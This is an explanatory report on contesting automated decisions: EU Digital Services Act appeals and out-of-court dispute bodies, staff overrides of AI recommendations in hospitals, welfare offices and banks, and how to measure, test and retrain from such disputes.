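Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer in the original example is right 90 percent of the time, she reverses 81 wrong removals and 21 correct ones. The reversal rate rises to 34 percent, even though her decisions are worse. Some reversals are also based on information the platform didn't have at first. A seller might get a listing back by sending a missing safety certificate. Cases like this could help explain the very high reversal rates at shopping sites.

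In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU, according to Social Media Today. Software made 93.8 percent of these decisions without human review, and TikTok said that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", which implies about 2.5 million wrong automated removals. Yet by Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same period.

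Some of the difference probably comes from complaints about other decisions, such as suspended accounts and rejected reports. But the accuracy figure may be too high. TikTok (2023) described the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. If TikTok still measures errors this way, it counts every wrong removal that nobody appeals as correct. The platform in the example would find 90 errors in 10,000 removals and report 99.1 percent accuracy, when the true figure was 98 percent.

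TikTok's worldwide figures also suggest an error rate above 2.4 percent. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. That is nearly 5 percent, and some wrongly removed videos were presumably never reviewed again. But the worldwide figure includes human decisions and leaves out comments, so it isn't directly comparable with the European one.

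Comparisons over time are also difficult. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the EU and 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025. The later total was four times as large, partly because TikTok had started to include comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The fall in accuracy to 97.6 percent may therefore reflect a different mix of content rather than worse software.

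### Errors that nobody appeals

When software wrongly removes a post, its author gets a notice and has a reason to complain. Wrongly leaving a harmful post online triggers no notice, so somebody has to see it, recognise the problem and report it. If the platform rejects the report, that person can use Articles 20 and 21 too, but may not care enough about a stranger's post to continue.

Figures from Automattic, which owns Tumblr, show how lopsided appeals can be. In the first half of 2025, it received 7,656 appeals from users whose posts or accounts it had acted against, and approved 43 percent. It also received 161 appeals about earlier reports. It rejected two of these, and the other 159 were invalid, usually because people had used the form for something else. Appeals therefore corrected more than 3,000 decisions against Tumblr's users, but no decisions to leave something online. These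 figures don't measure how many harmful posts stayed up.

Difficult reporting tools make the imbalance worse. Under Meta's binding commitments, people should be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from 11 to 20. Meta has four months to make the change.

Organisations can find some of the errors that individual users don't pursue. At Appeals Centre Europe, 39 percent of eligible disputes in the year to March 2026 asked for the removal of content that a platform had left up. Three civil-society groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre could examine, and it agreed with them in 68 percent. Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram after a football match. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these by the time of its report and agreed with Vigilia Tech in all of them.

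These groups look for posts that clearly break the rules, so their success rate doesn't show how often platforms miss hate speech. But their work does show that an appeals procedure catches more of these errors if someone is assigned to look for them. A hospital has the same problem with sepsis alerts that never appear, because a nurse can't object to a recommendation she didn't get.

### When the platform does not respond

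The Centre cannot judge a deleted video without seeing it. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default. If a post is still online, the Centre can use the user's link instead. This helps explain why it examined about two-thirds of the cases it decided about content left up, but only a third of those about content taken down.

People with suspended accounts have had the least chance of a real review. By March 2026 they had sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 disputes, over 5,000 of them eligible. The Centre asked platforms for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules, but it received the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. In the year to September 2026, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of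 content and received two. It reports that Meta has improved somewhat on suspensions.

When a user wins by default, the account stays suspended unless the platform decides to restore it, and nobody has learned whether the suspension was justified.

Making these default rulings binding would give platforms a strong reason to respond. It would also restore some accounts that platforms were right to suspend, perhaps including those of scammers. The Centre agreed with platforms in about 65 percent of the suspensions it could examine. If the same rate applied to the suspensions it could not examine, about two in three accounts restored by default would have deserved suspension. But platforms may have been more willing to send the Centre content when they expected to win, and the share would then be lower.

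### What non-binding rulings achieve

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) write in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because of fears that binding ones would in effect privatise the courts. Some users still benefit. TikTok told the Centre it had carried out a ruling in favour of a Romanian user it had suspended for hate speech. Meta restored a Czech artist's photograph about three months after the artist submitted a dispute.

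But the Centre knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had carried out, after sending them more than 1,000 in the three civil-society groups' cases. In the other cases, platforms either rejected the decision or did not reply. Article 24 requires platforms to report the share of outside decisions they implement, but the Centre complained in November 2026 that it was hard to see how often platforms implemented them.

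A ruling that a platform ignores can still be evidence. The Centre gave the Commission examples from the three groups for a report on systemic risks, meaning serious harms linked to how the largest platforms work. The DSA lists carrying out outside rulings as one way to reduce those risks. A regulator could therefore investigate a pattern of ignored rulings, though this is a slow remedy for someone whose account is an important source of income.

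The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, concluded that the system was operating and still developing. It found problems in five areas: which disputes are eligible, how platforms and outside bodies exchange information, how users hear about the bodies, fees, and whether platforms carry out the decisions.

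### Platforms' objections

Platforms object most strongly to the fees. All eleven certified bodies are free for users and charge the platform whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a partnership of online platforms, argue that this encourages many disputes rather than better decisions.

Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran an experiment in 2018 and 2019 in which participants played a game that imitated content moderation. An outside dispute process made the provider's decisions more accurate. But the process was binding, and the person complaining had to pay a fee that was "not negligible". The provider refunded the fee and paid for the dispute only if it lost, so it had a financial reason to get decisions right. That incentive is weaker if a platform pays the same whether its decision was good or bad.

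The DSA lets dispute settlement bodies charge users a nominal fee, but competition has removed it in practice. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee and never charged it, while Hungary's body dropped a fee of about ten euros in March 2026. CCIA Europe's *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from a trade association for technology companies, suggests a small fee, refunded if the user's claim is legitimate.

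A fee refunded to people who win their appeals would deter some hopeless disputes. With a five-euro fee, someone who values her post at five euros would appeal only if she thought her chance of winning was above 50 percent. If she valued it at one euro, that threshold would rise to about 83 percent. The fee would therefore also deter people with small but justified complaints, especially those who report a stranger's scam video and gain nothing personally from its removal.

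CCIA Europe also worries about duplicate complaints to several bodies, mass campaigns, uneven expertise and the privacy of users' data. Sending private messages to an outside organisation does need safeguards. Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025) adds that bodies differ in their procedures and in what they review. Some check only whether the platform applied its rule or the law correctly, while others also seem to consider due process and fundamental rights. Platforms also don't know exactly what "good faith" requires of them. These complaints are reasonable, but they don't explain why a platform would fail to send a post it has on file.

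The law already limits some abuse. A platform may refuse to engage if a body has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. Article 23 also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. By Maynard's count, platforms imposed 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. The suspensions may have stopped a lot of spam, but the platform decides which complaints against itself are unfounded, so somebody outside it should check a sample of these decisions.

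Outside disputes are still few compared with internal complaints, which are a real burden on staff. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous six months but far fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, which is about 4,200 per moderator, or more than 30 every working day, on top of their other work. But TikTok decides how many moderators to employ, and fewer wrong removals would mean fewer justified complaints.

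### What would work for staff disputes

An institution could give its staff the kind of information that the shopkeeper receives under Article 17. A benefits officer who receives a fraud flag would see the rule or main factors behind it, the facts the system used, and whether a person had already checked them. She could then dispute a particular fact instead of having to argue that the whole system was wrong.

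Deadlines also carry over from content moderation to other institutions, provided that missing one has a consequence. A welfare office could continue a claimant's payments if nobody answers an officer's dispute within five days. In a hospital, either starting or withholding a treatment may be safer, so what happens after a missed deadline has to depend on the decision. The institution should count unanswered disputes separately from those that a reviewer examined, because a missed deadline is not evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

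Staff need a second level of review outside the team that runs the model. As under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the reviewers' pay should not depend on who wins. Unlike under the DSA, an employer can make the reviewer's decision binding, because the fear of privatising the courts doesn't apply to an institution's internal decisions, such as a hospital's treatment decisions. The employer should also assign the reviewer, because staff who can choose may pick someone who usually agrees with them.

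The institution should publish how many disputes it received, upheld, rejected and left unanswered, and how many of the successful ones changed a decision. It can then use the details of the disputes to correct the model. But it shouldn't set managers a target for the reversal rate, which they could lower by telling reviewers to reject more disputes.

Other parts of the DSA are poorly suited to staff disputes. Blocking complaints from someone who often loses may be reasonable on a platform, but it could prevent a nurse from raising an important dispute later. Sixty-five days is far too long for most patients. An outside reviewer can often judge a video by watching it, but may lack evidence about a patient because nobody recorded it.

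The biggest difference between platform appeals and disputes inside an institution is motivation. A shopkeeper whose video has been removed wants it back, while a benefits officer has little to gain from disputing a flag. A welfare office that only copied a platform's complaint form might therefore hear from its staff as rarely as hospitals do under Martha's Rule. It would still need independent first judgements and random samples to find the errors that officers don't report.

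## Records, repair and tests of the procedure

To find out whether its dispute procedure works, a hospital or welfare office has to know what the model recommended in each case, what the staff member thought, who settled the dispute and which answer turned out to be right. Totals of complaints and reversals, which platforms count, are not enough for this.

### What to record

| Field | What it lets the institution measure |
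|---|---|
| The case, including what was on file at the time | Whether staff or the model lacked an important fact |
| Model version, threshold and equipment | Whether errors began after a change |
| The recommendation and any rule attached to it | Override rates in each direction, and whether the prediction or the rule failed |
| The person's judgement before seeing the recommendation | Disagreements that nobody raised |
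| The person's judgement afterwards | How often people switch to the model's answer, and whether they should have |
| Reason code | Which kinds of objection tend to be right |
| The reviewer's decision and the time it took | Reversal rates and delays |
| Later outcome, and how anyone found out | How many errors the procedure corrected and how many it created |

Software can fill in most of each dispute record. The staff member adds a judgement and a reason code, and the reviewer adds a decision. The institution should also keep the basic fields for recommendations that nobody disputed. Otherwise it may know that staff caught 40 errors but not whether the system made 50 or 500.

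The recommendation field needs some detail. The London panels overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes the AI as correct in these cases, but in 36 of them it had marked only places without cancer. A record that just said "recall" would not show this. In Henderson, the record would need both the sepsis alert and the protocol that turned it into an order for fluids, since the hospital might have to repair only the protocol.

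### Two measures, and why the override rate isn't one of them

Let W be the number of wrong recommendations in some period and R the number of right ones. Then:

share of model errors corrected = wrong recommendations put right / W

share of correct outputs wrongly overruled = right recommendations overturned / R

The procedure's sensitivity is the share of wrong recommendations it corrects, and one minus its specificity is the share of right recommendations it overturns. The procedure reduces errors overall only if it corrects more recommendations than it wrongly overturns. A model that is right 95 percent of the time makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so wrongly overturning 1 percent of the right recommendations cancels the benefit of correcting 19 percent of the wrong ones.

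Here are both measures for the earlier example of 10,000 cases, with a reviewer who is right in 80 percent of disputes:

| | Staff raise every disagreement | Staff raise 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors corrected | 360 of 500 (72%) | 144 of 500 (29%) |
| Correct outputs overruled | 190 of 9,500 (2%) | 76 of 9,500 (0.8%) |
| Reversal rate | 39% | 39% |

The reversal rate is the same in both columns, although the silent staff leave 216 more of the model's errors uncorrected.

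An override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and staff in each office override 500, a rate of 5 percent. In the first office, 400 overrides correct an error and 100 are mistakes. With the 100 errors staff missed, that leaves 200 wrong decisions. In the second, only 100 overrides correct an error and 400 are mistakes, which leaves 800 wrong decisions, including the 400 errors staff missed.

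Reviewers with different habits can have the same override rate, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart. Among the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, one group looked at the AI's highlighted image in only about 8 percent of its alerts and another in about 45 percent, yet both groups agreed with 81 percent of the AI's flags. Radiologists who looked at the image more often than the first group but less often than the second agreed with 91 percent. The study suggests that the first group was bypassing the alerts and the second was vetting them.

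An overall override rate also doesn't show which kind of recommendation people reject. Across all scans, the radiologists rejected about 16 percent of the AI's flags and 2 percent of its all-clears, for a combined rate of about 3 percent. That combined rate would hardly change if they began to reject fewer flags but more all-clears.

### From single disputes to a repair

An institution can seldom work out what to fix from one dispute. If several nurses dispute sepsis alerts for dialysis patients, someone should measure the size of the problem by reviewing every alert for a dialysis patient, including undisputed ones, and counting how many led to an order for fluids. Reason codes for wrong entries suggest a problem with the data source, while codes for missing facts suggest a problem with the model's inputs or a rule that needs an exception. If staff reject too many flags of every kind, the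 threshold may be wrong.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites belonging to two services. The AI scores each woman's mammograms and recommends a recall if the score is above a threshold. It processed 9,266 cases in the background without influencing care, so no reader could overrule it. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from around 2016, but it needed changing in London. They wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader, and they checked this after about two weeks.

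| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Under the original threshold, the AI would have recalled roughly 440 of 3,678 women, compared with about 175 for the first readers. In live use, arbitration panels would have had to handle most of the extra recalls one at a time, and do so again the next month. Kelly and colleagues changed the threshold instead. Service 1 then just met the target, while service 2 still missed it by more than 3 points.

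Resetting the threshold made sense because the AI still had a 98 percent chance of scoring a breast with cancer above one without, the same as in the older data. The equipment had partly changed. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3 percent of those imaged on its older one. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can handle moderate changes like these, but that a substantial change in how machines produce images may require retraining.

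The study's weakness is that it used recall rates in place of accuracy, because nobody yet knew which women would develop cancer. It included only 73 cancers found at screening. An AI that recalls more women than a human reader may be finding cancers the reader misses, and a target tied to the human recall rate would discard some of those cancers too. For the study by Warren and colleagues, the developer chose the first threshold using 10,000 cases from each centre, as it advised doing before any clinical use. The London result implies that those cases need to be recent as well as local.

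### After a radiologist clicks "reject AI"

Radiology departments are still working out how to handle disagreements with AI findings. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports on a discussion at a European radiology congress in March. Peter Mildenberger has a pilot project that would let radiologists reject an AI finding in their image-viewing software. Sergey Morozov, a consultant on radiology AI, said somebody then has to check what they rejected.

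Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, estimated that users see discrepancies in perhaps 5 to 10 percent of reports. Many are harmless, but he thinks departments should collect them all. Very few reach the published safety data, partly because a busy radiologist won't search a manual for an email address to report one case.

Harvey looks for trends in disagreements with the AI. He suspects the AI when everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with it, and the radiologist when only one does. That is a sensible place to start, but a whole department can share a mistake, and the outlier may be the only person still checking, so the department needs to look at outcomes before it decides who is wrong. Some people at the congress worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. A department could ease that worry by removing names before the people who maintain the AI see the disputes, and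 by investigating an individual only when outcomes suggest harm.

Morozov wants a governance committee with the power to act on the results, including by retiring a system. Without one, clicking "reject" only adds a record to a database.

Pooling data helps a department judge whether its disagreement with an AI system is unusual. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects AI results, patient and examination details, and information from the radiologist's report. Departments can compare themselves with others that use the same or similar products, and the American College of Radiology's *Assess AI Report User Guide* lists a dashboard for "concordance", or agreement. In Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, the college's Wald said such programmes are needed because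 an AI may not work in a given practice as it did in testing before sale.

Suppose radiologists at one hospital accept 70 percent of a product's flags and those elsewhere accept 90 percent. The hospital has good reason to check its scanners and settings. But agreement with the final report is a poor measure of accuracy if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing it, because deference to the AI raises agreement just as a better model would. A department can use a registry to decide where to look, but it needs follow-up or a test with known answers to determine who was right.

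### How banks track overrides

Banks have been doing this for much longer. A credit-scoring model gives each applicant a score, and the bank normally lends to those above a cut-off. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, explains how to monitor exceptions, called overrides, in its examiners' handbook *Credit Card Lending* (2021). A low-side override approves someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses someone above it. According to the OCC, banks typically track overrides by reason, score band, sales channel and the analyst who approved the credit, and generally set limits on both types.

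The handbook recommends testing low-side overrides by comparing them with the applicants who only just passed. If staff know something that the score leaves out, the people they approve from just below the cut-off should repay at least as well. In the OCC's sample table, where the cut-off appears to be 650, about 8 percent of the loans in the band just below it went bad, compared with 5 percent in the band just above, so the overrides fail the test. But staff approved only 60 people in the lower band, and the difference amounts to about two bad loans. A real bank with these results should therefore wait for more data before blaming its analysts.

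High-side overrides are harder to judge because the bank can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. It could learn more by lending small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants its staff wanted to refuse, though some would default.

Overrides may show that the model lacks important information, and the OCC says their number and quality may support changing the cut-off, the lending criteria or the model. It also warns that too many overrides can weaken the model and may be a sign of illegal discrimination. A bank should therefore check who gets loans through overrides, as well as whether those borrowers repay.

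The Basel Framework, a set of international banking standards published by the Bank for International Settlements, includes rules for banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must identify overrides, track the overrides' performance separately and name the people responsible for approving them. They must also monitor cases in which staff left out variables or altered inputs. Applied to job centres, this rule would cover the Polish clerks who changed an answer to get the profile they wanted. The unit that monitors the ratings must be independent of the people who make the loans.

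US guidance has recently become looser. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told bank managers to review how overrides performed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that document in April, along with the main 2011 guidance on model risk. The replacement guidance covers validation and monitoring but sets no enforceable standards, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. The credit-card handbook was still on the OCC's site in July 2026, although it refers to the withdrawn documents. The OCC's list of 2026 bulletins up to 2 December includes no title about a new version.

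On 4 November the OCC also gave its examiners a framework for AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework includes sections on human oversight, performance monitoring and testing (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it doesn't create new supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC's guidance therefore presents override tracking as prudent practice rather than a duty.

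### A seeded test

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The software tracks the inserted images and counts how many the screeners catch. An institution can run a similar test with AI recommendations by taking old cases with known answers, attaching wrong recommendations like those the model really makes, and mixing these cases into the normal workload.

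Seeding known errors saves time because real errors are rare. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring their AI's performance in one group of women to within 5 points would require about 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A benefits office can seed 100 errors in a few months.

Suppose it does, and its staff and reviewers correct 60 of them. The share corrected is p = 60 percent, and the usual 95 percent margin of error with n seeded cases is

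1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.096.

The true share is therefore probably between 50 and 70 percent. The office would need four times as many seeded cases to halve that margin.

The office can also use the record to see at which step the other 40 went uncorrected. If staff accepted 28 and reviewers wrongly rejected disputes about the remaining 12, even perfect reviewers would raise the score only to 72.

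Correct outputs that the procedure overrules are easier to find among real cases, because every one of them is an overturned recommendation. Suppose the office handled 10,000 real recommendations in the same year and overturned 585. Experts who don't know which side won re-examine a random 200 of these and find that 97, or about 49 percent, should have stood. The office therefore wrongly overruled about 285 recommendations, give or take 40, and corrected about 300 errors.

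If those 300 are 60 percent of the model's errors, the model made about 500 errors, though any number from 400 to 600 is consistent with the data. Reviewers then wrongly overruled 285 of 9,500 correct outputs, or 3 percent. Because they corrected 300 errors and introduced 285, the office has only 15 fewer errors than if it had followed the model every time. It should ask reviewers for better evidence before they overturn an output. Encouraging more disputes is less urgent.

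Seeded errors have to be about as hard to notice as real ones, or the 60 percent will overstate how many real errors staff notice. They also shouldn't be too common relative to real errors. Adding 100 a year changes the job only a little if the model already makes 500, but if it makes 100, it doubles the number of errors staff meet and may make them more alert than usual.

The software must also stop a seeded case before anyone acts on it, so that no real claimant loses a payment. Staff should know that the office runs such tests but not which cases are seeded. Hospitals can seed stored scans and records, but to test bedside decisions they would need to rehearse with a simulated patient.

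### Accepted recommendations and rejected disputes

Reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations checks the results of the seeded test. In this example, 9,415 real recommendations were accepted, and about 200 of them are expected to be wrong, so a random review of 1,000 should find about 21 errors. If it finds 50, reviewers are missing real errors more often than seeded ones, and the office needs seeded errors that are harder to spot.

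Model errors are much more common among rejected disputes than among undisputed recommendations. In the earlier example where staff raise every disagreement, the reviewer sides with the model in 850 disputes, and staff are right in 90 (11 percent) of them. A second review of 100 rejected disputes would therefore find about 11 model errors, while a review of 100 undisputed recommendations would probably find one or none. The office still needs the random review to find errors that staff and the model share.

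Later outcomes don't always show who was right. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* acknowledges this problem in breast screening. If the AI flagged a woman and the radiologists did not recall her, she got no further tests, so any cancer would be found only later, if at all. The records therefore favour the radiologists. Counting cancers found at or after the next screening corrects some of this bias. When a hospital rejects staff disputes, it could also order the missing test for a random sample of the patients concerned, where the test is safe.

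Later tests can mislead as well. Only 3.8 percent of the patients in Goldsmith-Pinkham's follow-up data had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54 percent of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. An outcome recorded only as "no clot" would not distinguish these cases, so the record should include how and when the outcome became known.

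### Retraining on disputes

Settled disputes can be useful training data because each one includes a case the model may have got wrong and a reviewer's answer, but some of those answers are mistaken. The reviewer who is right in 80 percent of disputes makes fewer mistakes in them than the 95 percent accurate model, so training that model on the reviewer's answers might help. The same reviewer makes more than twice as many mistakes in disputes as the 99 percent accurate model, so retraining would teach that model worse answers than its own.

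Mistakes that follow a pattern do the most damage when a model is trained on them, because the model learns the pattern. In both London and Scotland, panels sometimes dismissed an AI's mark because the image hadn't changed since the last mammogram. If a hospital records each of these dismissals as "no cancer" and retrains the AI on the records, the AI learns to ignore slow-growing cancers that look the same from one screening to the next. Radiologists then disagree with it less often, so the override rate falls, agreement in the registry rises, and the update looks like a success.

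A hospital can reduce this risk by training the model on outcomes that don't depend on who won the dispute, such as a biopsy result or a cancer that appeared later. It should add a random sample of undisputed cases, because disputes alone overrepresent the patients about whom people and the model disagree. It should also keep some cases with known answers out of training, then run the old and new versions on them before switching. If the new version agrees more with the reviewers but gets more of those cases wrong, the hospital should keep the old one.
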